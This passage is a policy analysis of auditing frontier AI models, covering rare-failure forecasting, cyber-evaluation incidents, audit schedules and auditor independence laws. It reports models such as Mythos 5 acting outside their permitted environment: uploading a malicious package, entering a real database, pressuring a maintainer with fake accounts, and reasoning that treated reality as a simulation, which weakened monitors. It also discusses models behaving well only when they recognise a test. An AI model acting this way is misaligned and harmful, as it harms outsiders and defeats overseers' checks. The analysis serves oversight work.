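The formula also assumes that trials are independent, that test requests resemble real ones, and that the grader notices every failure. Auditors can rarely count on any of these assumptions. If 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and failure depends mostly on the scenario, the auditor has closer to 100 independent trials and a bound of 3%. If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles.

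Real users are a bigger problem, because some of them try to make the model fail. An attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again and share it, so a failure that was one in a million during testing can become common within a day. Other users give the model tasks that no tester thought of.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request produces the harmful output, and then estimate how high that probability would be for the riskiest requests in a much larger sample.

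The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It lets a tester forecast a realistic danger before seeing any harmful output. The method assumes the negative logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful output shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10^-8 chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^-6 chance. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. It should shrink to 4.5 for 10,000 requests and to about 3.4 for 100,000, a chance of roughly one in 2,400.

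Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether a small sample of requests could forecast the worst result in a much larger one. They used Claude models from 2024 and 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and in 72% of cases across all sample sizes. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they reassure the developer, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

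A factor of ten is still a wide margin, the difference between 1,000 failures a day and 10,000. Most of the forecasts also predicted only the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate, although a smaller experiment that counted other harmful answers gave encouraging results. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests come from the same mix as real ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. They extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand, while popular models receive billions of requests. An auditor could reasonably use the method to decide which risks need more testing, but not to certify that a failure will never happen.

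### When a model takes reality for a test

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Claude Mythos 5 carried out the most serious attack. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, apparently to check it for security problems. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

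Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the first three incidents mainly as operational failures by models that believed their targets were part of the exercise. Six weeks later the company withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

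The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. With or without these signs, the model kept acting outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays. It gave up the original upload route only after the researchers inserted a line stating plainly that the host was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

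Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, so a test of whether models can tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed this failure. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction cut it to zero.

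Before the incidents, Anthropic had reported milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, so this type of failure was known. Its pre-release tests did not show how severe it could be, because none of them combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution.

Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because staff found it more usable, but now calls removing the exercises a mistake. A forecast based on training compute could not have distinguished the two versions.

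### When a model recognises the test

AISI had an incident in July 2026 during an exercise in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. It ran the exercise 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

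Models like these have no single failure rate that an auditor could measure, because the rate depends so heavily on the situation. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. By contrast, Anthropic found the six runs in its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 that it thought might have had internet access. That is one in 23,500, and at that rate an auditor would need about 70,000 such runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one attack. But four of the six were runs of the same exercise and attacked the same company.

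In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI attack with simulated tools. Long-running agents periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, the model attacked in every replay, although it usually acknowledged, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in three of 25 replays after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor way to predict its behaviour.

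They also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran a similar simulation and counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
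| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 performed worst of these models in both simulations. For Mythos 5.1, the two rates differ by a factor of about 100, partly because Anthropic used a broader definition. Anthropic also warns that its automated tester actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. An auditor who quoted either figure as Mythos 5.1's failure rate would mislead readers, but the finding that Mythos 5 ranks worst is fairly reliable.

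A model that recognises a simulation may attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of AISI's runs, and in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tools were returning invented results. The test can also understate the danger, because a model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave well only while it is being tested. Mythos 5 said it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models said so much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

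One recommendation is to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model states that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification while attacking real people. A model that can't reliably tell simulation from reality needs to behave well in both, even if, as a developer might object, it is usually right about being in a simulation.

When a model passes a test, testers also need to know why. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in the AISI challenges, but its written reasons were mainly about practical obstacles, not the harm or the rules. A more capable model can overcome such obstacles. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted delivery in 7% of runs, and the later Astra did so in 32%.

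An auditor can reduce these distortions by basing tests on records of real use and by varying the signs that reveal a test, as the hiring researchers did when they stopped showing models obvious copies of one application. The auditor should also report how often the model recognised the test, and compare its behaviour in the runs where it did and didn't. This comparison is limited because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

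### What the law should demand

Lawmakers could require developers to show that their models are predictable, as regulators require of aircraft makers. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation authority's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could show by testing alone that an aircraft meets this target, since that would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error. Aircraft makers can instead calculate the error rate from the known failure rates of separate parts and from backup systems. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, so a developer could not prove that its model met a similar target. The European Parliament's wording, "appropriate levels", sets no numerical target, but it is too vague to enforce.

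The alternative is to require developers to be honest about what they can't predict and to be able to stop a model that goes wrong. Critics can fairly object that this would let a company release an erratic model with a long list of warnings. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted was not a customer and had no reason to read any warnings.

Firm minimum standards make sense for narrow uses where trials are easy to run. A regulator could require an agent that issues refunds to pass thousands of varied test cases before it works unattended. Rabanser and colleagues would make the requirements stricter as agents become more autonomous, because an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful for assisting a person but dangerous when it works unattended. As with bias tests, deployers would have to do much of this work.

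For the foundation model itself, a duty to report the limits of testing honestly would be demanding enough if the law specified what to report. The law could require a developer to publish the number of independent scenarios it tested, the failures it found, the upper bound these results place on the failure rate, and how often the model recognised that it was being tested. An auditor could check all of these against the developer's records. Such a duty should routinely produce admissions like Anthropic's statement that its own audits had missed the problem.

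Developers also need to test whether they can stop a model. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of the incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. An older filter from its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of an unreleased research model's actions in another incident. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half.

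Stopping a model also comes too late to prevent some harms. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, but the 15 systems had already installed it. If lawmakers accept the ability to stop a model as a substitute for predictability, they would need to ask for stronger evidence before an open release, since the developer can't recall the copies.

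## Repeating audits as models change

A test result applies to the version of the model that the testers had. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that a jump in ability doesn't always require a new release.

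An audit can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. A developer may rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to a new tool, or let it work longer on each task. AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens in the tests it uses to track trends, to keep results comparable, and warns that this understates what models can do. When GPT-6.2 Astra attacked a much harder network later in the year, its median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit.

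Users change too. Many more attackers will target a model once anyone can use it, even if a few hundred vetted companies have used it without trouble. Researchers also find better ways to draw out abilities a model already had, for example with software that divides a task among several copies of the model. An auditor may then have to withdraw a finding even though the model hasn't changed.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, that multiplies the length by

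2^(12 / 4.7) ≈ 5.9.

The estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Even so, a yearly audit of hacking ability could be badly out of date well before the next one.

### What sets off a new review

| Trigger | Where it applies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Illinois's independent audit, yearly from 2028 | Changes between audits |
| New or substantially modified model | Developers' own reports in the EU and the three states | Small changes that add up |
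| Serious incident | Developers' own risk reports under the EU Code of Practice | Incidents that nobody notices |
| Continuous monitoring | Only proposed | Rare failures, and models outside the monitored service |

The Illinois General Assembly chose a yearly schedule, under which a large developer must "annually retain" an auditor. Neither the release of a new model nor the developer's yearly review of its safety framework requires a new audit. The section on audits also sets no deadline for finishing the work, so an auditor hired in January could report in November on evidence from the spring.

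The summaries on internal use are due more often, normally every three months, but they only have to cover "any assessment" of the risk. A developer that did no assessment in a quarter would seem to have nothing to send.

Congress may also settle on a yearly audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill, requires a compliance audit once a year. It grew out of the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That figure is unconfirmed because the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives no frequency.

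The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering the ways an assessment can go out of date. Signatories must update their risk report on a model when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model is used, serious incidents and better test methods. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, signatories must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed. However, developers carry out these assessments themselves and decide when their case has weakened.

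Continuous monitoring would take some of that decision away from the developer. An auditor's program could send the same 1,000 forbidden requests to the public service every day and count the refusals. If the model normally refuses 91.5% of them, a fall to 88% would be about four times the random error, large enough to justify contacting the developer. The alarm needs a high threshold, because the usual 5% significance level would produce about 18 false alarms a year. The program would quickly detect a loosened filter or a switch to a weaker model, but it could not test a model that only the developer's staff can use.

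### An August audit read in December

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no planted way in. A model had to take administrative control of the computers in the research division without human help.

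AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed of Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, a result that a model with a success rate below 78% would achieve less than 5% of the time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and that a twelfth stopped because of an unrelated fault. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

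Suppose an auditor had finished a yearly audit of OpenAI on 31 August. The newest model it could have covered thoroughly was GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rating for cybersecurity | High | Critical |
| Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Refusals when testers tried to get round its cyber safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |

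The FrontierCyber results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a firm that tested the model with OpenAI, and the refusal rates come from OpenAI itself. A regulator reading the August audit in December would have read that OpenAI's best fully assessed model was one level below Critical. The audit would have understated both what OpenAI's models could do and how well they refused to do it. A careful auditor would have added that OpenAI could not yet rule out the Critical level for Astra. But OpenAI had settled that question by 1 September, and the next yearly audit might not have appeared until August 2027.

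Zero Energy is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router error let the models reach internal systems too easily. These caveats matter much less when comparing models, because the older model failed the same exercise.

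The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The August audit would have been only three months old. The centre also expects openly available models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, so criminals could have that ability before a second yearly audit described it.

Other triggers would have prompted an audit sooner in this case. A review after serious incidents would have started in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A review of each new model would have covered Astra before its release. Neither review could have used Zero Energy for testing unless someone had begun building it months earlier. Tests also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

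### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A finding in the August audit might have read:

> No model that the developer uses or sells can reliably take control of a hardened company network without human help. This finding expires on 28 February 2027, or earlier if the developer changes a tested model's weights; gives a tested model a tool not listed in the annex, or more than 100 million tokens per task; starts using any model, even internally, that scores over 10 percentage points higher on the annexed tests; or learns that one of its models has carried out such an attack. The developer must notify the auditor and the regulator within three days of any of these events.

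The condition about other models is essential. A finding about GPT-5.6 Sol alone would still have been true in December, since Sol never broke into Zero Energy. Astra scored 23 points higher than Sol on FrontierCyber, so a condition based on that test would have made the finding expire as soon as OpenAI's staff began using Astra.

An auditor can use software to check some of these conditions, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights each day. For the others, it relies on the developer, which has an incentive to keep a favourable finding valid. If the conditions are so strict that a finding lapses with every minor update, readers will stop paying attention to the notices, and a developer with an expired finding will look no worse than its competitors.

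The Illinois Act doesn't require expiry dates or conditions, but its list of contents for the report doesn't prevent an auditor from adding them. Its ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a developer that kept advertising a finding it knew had lapsed.

### When is a changed model a new one?

When a rule requires a review of each "substantially modified" model, its effect depends on who defines that term. In Illinois, the developer's own safety framework describes how the developer decides whether a model qualifies. A developer could therefore adopt a narrow definition, follow it and pass the audit.

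The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights or adding a feature, that "necessitates" a risk assessment. The Commerce Department would have to set detailed criteria within 180 days. The definition is partly circular, because it is meant to establish when an assessment is necessary. It also focuses on deployment, so the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint might not have counted if Anthropic had offered it to the same customers with the same features, even though it could do something no model had done before.

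The EU's threshold for modified models, a third of the original training compute, is easier to apply, but a company could evade it by splitting a large change into small updates. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company could make ten updates of 3.5 × 10^24 operations each, using almost as much compute in total as the original training, while each update stayed below a third of the threshold. If the Commission added the updates together, the company would cross the threshold with the fourth.

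Illinois already counts later training when it determines whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations. Regulators could also add up the effects of successive modifications on a model's abilities. Suppose a developer treats an update as substantial, and so due for review, only if it raises the success rate on a hacking test by more than 10 percentage points. Eight updates of 5 points each would take the model from 20% to 60% without a review. If the test has 100 tasks, a 5-point rise is also too small to distinguish from chance, so the developer could honestly report no clear change after each update. Comparing each update with the last audited version would trigger a review at the third update, when the total rise reaches 15 points.

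A looser trigger also has a drawback. If every change to the weights required a new audit, a developer that updated its model weekly would have to produce 52 reports a year, and its customers would probably not read them.

### Frequent or thorough

Suppose an audit team has 12 person-months a year for one developer, and each audit takes one person-month to arrange access and read the background documents.

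| Audits a year | Person-months of examination per audit | Total for the year | Growth in task length between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 5.9 times |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 times |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 times |

*Growth assumes that AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months continues.*

Doing two audits instead of one loses little total examination time and greatly reduces how out of date the findings can become, but each audit is less than half as deep. METR took more than seven weeks to review one section of one Anthropic report, and it found an unanswered survey question of a kind that a hurried reviewer could easily miss. A team with two person-months might only have time to check that the survey existed.

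The best argument for fewer, deeper audits is that much of what an auditor examines changes slowly, such as whether managers can stop a release or whether staff record their tests. Developers also need time to act on recommendations, and an auditor who returns after three months may find the same problems half fixed. Good tests take a long time to build, as Zero Energy did, and a developer that sees the same test every quarter can train its models to pass it. A hurried audit with a recent date may also reassure people more than it should.

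Reviews before release can delay safety fixes. If OpenAI had been able to add Astra's stronger safeguards to GPT-5.6 Sol in an update, a six-week wait for an auditor would have left the old version in use. In OpenAI's tests, 41% of attempts to get around the old version's safeguards succeeded, compared with 8.5% for Astra. Lawmakers could let developers release safety fixes immediately and have them reviewed afterwards. Developers would then be tempted to label ordinary upgrades as fixes, so an automated test should confirm before release that the update doesn't raise the model's scores on dangerous tasks.

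One in-depth audit a year makes sense for checking how a company is run, but it is too slow for abilities that can double in five months. The auditor could reserve two of its 12 person-months for short retests of those abilities when a new model arrives or an earlier finding expires, and still spend most of its time on the main audit. Illinois could allow this with little change to its law, which already requires developers to publish a report with each new model. The law could also require the auditor to state in that report which of its earlier findings still hold.

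## Keeping auditors competent and independent

An auditor who retests a developer's models several times a year gets to know the company well, but also comes to depend on it for access, information and usually money. Few people can do this work. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and its founder, Beth Barnes, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI. This background helps because someone who has worked in a lab knows which records exist and what staff tend to leave out of them, but it can also mean judging former colleagues. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so a shared past doesn't always make an auditor lenient.

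The audited company usually also chooses the auditor. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. This pressure can lead auditors to write milder reports even if no one at the company asks them to.

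Auditors also have too few potential clients to afford losing one. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards once one listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. An organisation that audited all six companies in the White House Accord for equal fees and did nothing else would get 16.7% of its income from each, which is above that threshold.

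METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows both problems. The investigators had six days to examine the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. They did most of the reading with GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation", and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. At a minute per message, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them all, and ten people would need about three. A larger auditing profession could have checked much more of the evidence by hand.

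### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), makes it illegal from 1 January 2029 to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its safety framework, as SB 53 requires, would therefore count. A review like METR's of Anthropic's risk report might not, and a researcher who tests a public chatbot from outside probably would not need to register.

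To register, an auditor pays a yearly fee and supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure, but nobody examines its skills. The law requires the auditor to staff each audit with people who collectively have the expertise for it, but the agency investigates only after someone reports a violation. It can then remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

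The conflict rules are more specific:

- The auditor may have no financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the developer.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit.
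- Nobody may audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at the developer, or in which they materially took part, during the previous 12 months.

Suppose an engineer runs a developer's hacking tests until 1 June 2029 and then joins an audit firm. The firm can't assign the engineer to audit those tests until June 2030. A colleague who left the developer's advertising department on the same day could start at once, unless some other tie, such as shares in the company, prevented it.

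The law requires no gap in the other direction, when an auditor goes to work for a company they have audited. An earlier draft barred such moves for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only until the audit ends, so an auditor can start salary talks with the company days later. This is the weakest of the rules, since developers are likely to be the best-paying employers for people with these skills. The legislature may have dropped the 12-month ban because it could discourage good researchers, who are in short supply, from becoming auditors.

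The auditor's report must state the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must also describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. But the auditor owes the report only to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

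The law makes compliance easier for licensed accountants. If they follow their profession's standards, it treats them as meeting its independence rules, and also its reporting rules if they cover the same subjects. Accountants have long dealt with conflicts of interest but have much less experience with neural networks, and their general duty of professional competence will have to compensate for that inexperience.

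### Designated verifiers and the governor's order

The second law creates a higher class of auditor, the independent verification organisation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It requires the same agency to write criteria for designating these organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. The company may pay the organisation at market rates, as long as no payment depends on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. Each designated organisation will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding.

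An earlier version went further by proposing a commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law instead has working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they will help decide who may inspect their employers.

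Neither law requires any developer to have an audit. SB 813 offers a small incentive to have one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, this might count as mitigation for the company. The audit could also hurt the company if it described the fault that later caused the harm.

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the agency's deadlines forward. Summaries disagree about the registry's deadline, and Mondaq's article gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The December date is almost certainly right, because Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) also gives it and it fits Mondaq's remark that the order moved some deadlines up by about a year. The May date is for the criteria for verification organisations.

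| Step | Deadline in the laws | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for stronger laws | None | 16 November 2026 |
| Criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Registry of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The order's earlier date for the criteria may matter most in Illinois. Auditors there must be competent from January 2028, and a California designation would be a convenient way to prove their competence.

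The order also asked experts whether frontier developers should have to host a verification organisation in their laboratories for regular audits, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that licensed verifiers assess models continually, with sufficient access to them, and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The checks would cover training, development and deployment, as Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) explains. Verifiers could work in the laboratory or through a secure connection. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or expertise, and should consider assigning verifiers to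 companies itself. These proposals all need new legislation.

In November, OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Working inside a company lets auditors see decisions as people make them, but they may also start to share the staff's assumptions or help with the work. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If Goodfire materially shaped a training process, AB 1405's rule on self-review would bar it from auditing that process later.

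### What happened under other audit duties

New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, and its experience is the closest precedent in the United States. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer decides whether its own tool meets that test.

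For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An employer with no covered tool has nothing to post, and an outsider can't tell it from one that is ignoring the law, so the figures don't show that the 373 employers with no audit report found broke the law.

The city did little better at telling them apart. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and operators misrouted three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline.

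Frontier developers could avoid audits in the same way. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that wrongly decides its model took less than 10^26 operations to train from one that is exempt. Lawmakers could require any company that trains a model with more than, for example, a tenth of the threshold to file its compute estimate, whether or not it thinks the audit duty applies. Regulators should not share the city's difficulty in keeping track of thousands of employers, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

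Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of the New York regime and concluded that the law had not clearly defined an independent auditor, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the makers of the tools. AB 1405 addresses the unclear definition, but only a right of access like the one in Illinois addresses the difficulty of getting data.

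The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules on independence. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The table compares these rules with AB 1405 and with the American rules for auditing listed companies' accounts.

| | California's AB 1405 | EU platform audits | US audits of listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
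| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The platform | A committee of independent directors |
| Limit on earlier ties | 12 months, for people who worked on the subject | 12 months without related consulting by the audit firm | No bookkeeping or certain other services for the same client |
| Limit on later ties | None after the audit | 12 months without related consulting | One year before a member of the audit team can take a top finance job without costing the firm the client |
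| Longest run | No limit | 10 years in a row for the firm | Five years in a row for the lead partner |
| Who gets the report | The company | The regulator and the public | The regulator and the public |

The first EU audit reports appeared in November 2024, many of them from large accounting firms. EY, for example, audited both Google and Meta. The audits probably did not catch the first big offender, X. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, but it had published its preliminary findings in July 2024, four months before the first audit reports. Audits in the EU have worked alongside a regulator with its own investigators, so a state that relies on audits alone should expect less from them.

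Under an EU rule that would transfer easily, a platform whose audit is less than fully positive has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. AB 1405 requires auditors to suggest remedies but does not require the company to respond.

### Who should pick the auditor and who should pay

Public accreditation, as in SB 813, can keep out unqualified auditors. It does much less about soft pressure, because an accredited auditor still wants the company to hire it again. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). A licence based on today's methods could also, therefore, certify people in tests that don't work and keep out a newcomer with better ones. The agency's duty to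 regularly revise its criteria reduces that risk if it has enough staff to do so.

An overseer would inspect the auditors' work after they finish. Congress created one for accountants in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the biggest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. In its 2024 inspections, 39% of the audits it reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The figure for 2023 was 46%. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than these figures suggest. But these firms have detailed standards and a century of practice, and without the inspections investors would not know how often their audits fall short. Safety auditors have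 neither detailed standards nor long experience, and nobody inspects their work.

Changing who pays auditors has the best experimental support. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a system in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one, and the factories then polluted less. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which had the largest effect.

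A second team can repeat an auditor's tests and check dates, just as it could remeasure a chimney's emissions, but it can't verify a judgement that a safety framework is adequate in the same way. If an auditor reports 50 checkable results and misstates 10 of them, a second team that rechecks five at random has a 69% chance of catching at least one misstatement, which should make most auditors careful.

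The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation, funding and independence. Developers could fairly object that an assigned auditor might lack the right skills or also work for a rival. Letting the developer strike one name from a list of three would address most of that objection. The California report's other funding idea, a surcharge on audit fees to pay for public computing, is less promising. It would add more to the price of a thorough audit than a quick one, giving a company that can set the scope another reason to keep it small.

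Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, don't depend on developers for business. The EU appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. According to The Next Web, the panel can alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, which activates its powers of investigation, and a third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. But governments also buy AI and want their own countries' companies to succeed, and they have trouble matching the laboratories' salaries. They seem better suited to testing for a few grave dangers and rechecking private auditors' work than to doing every audit themselves.

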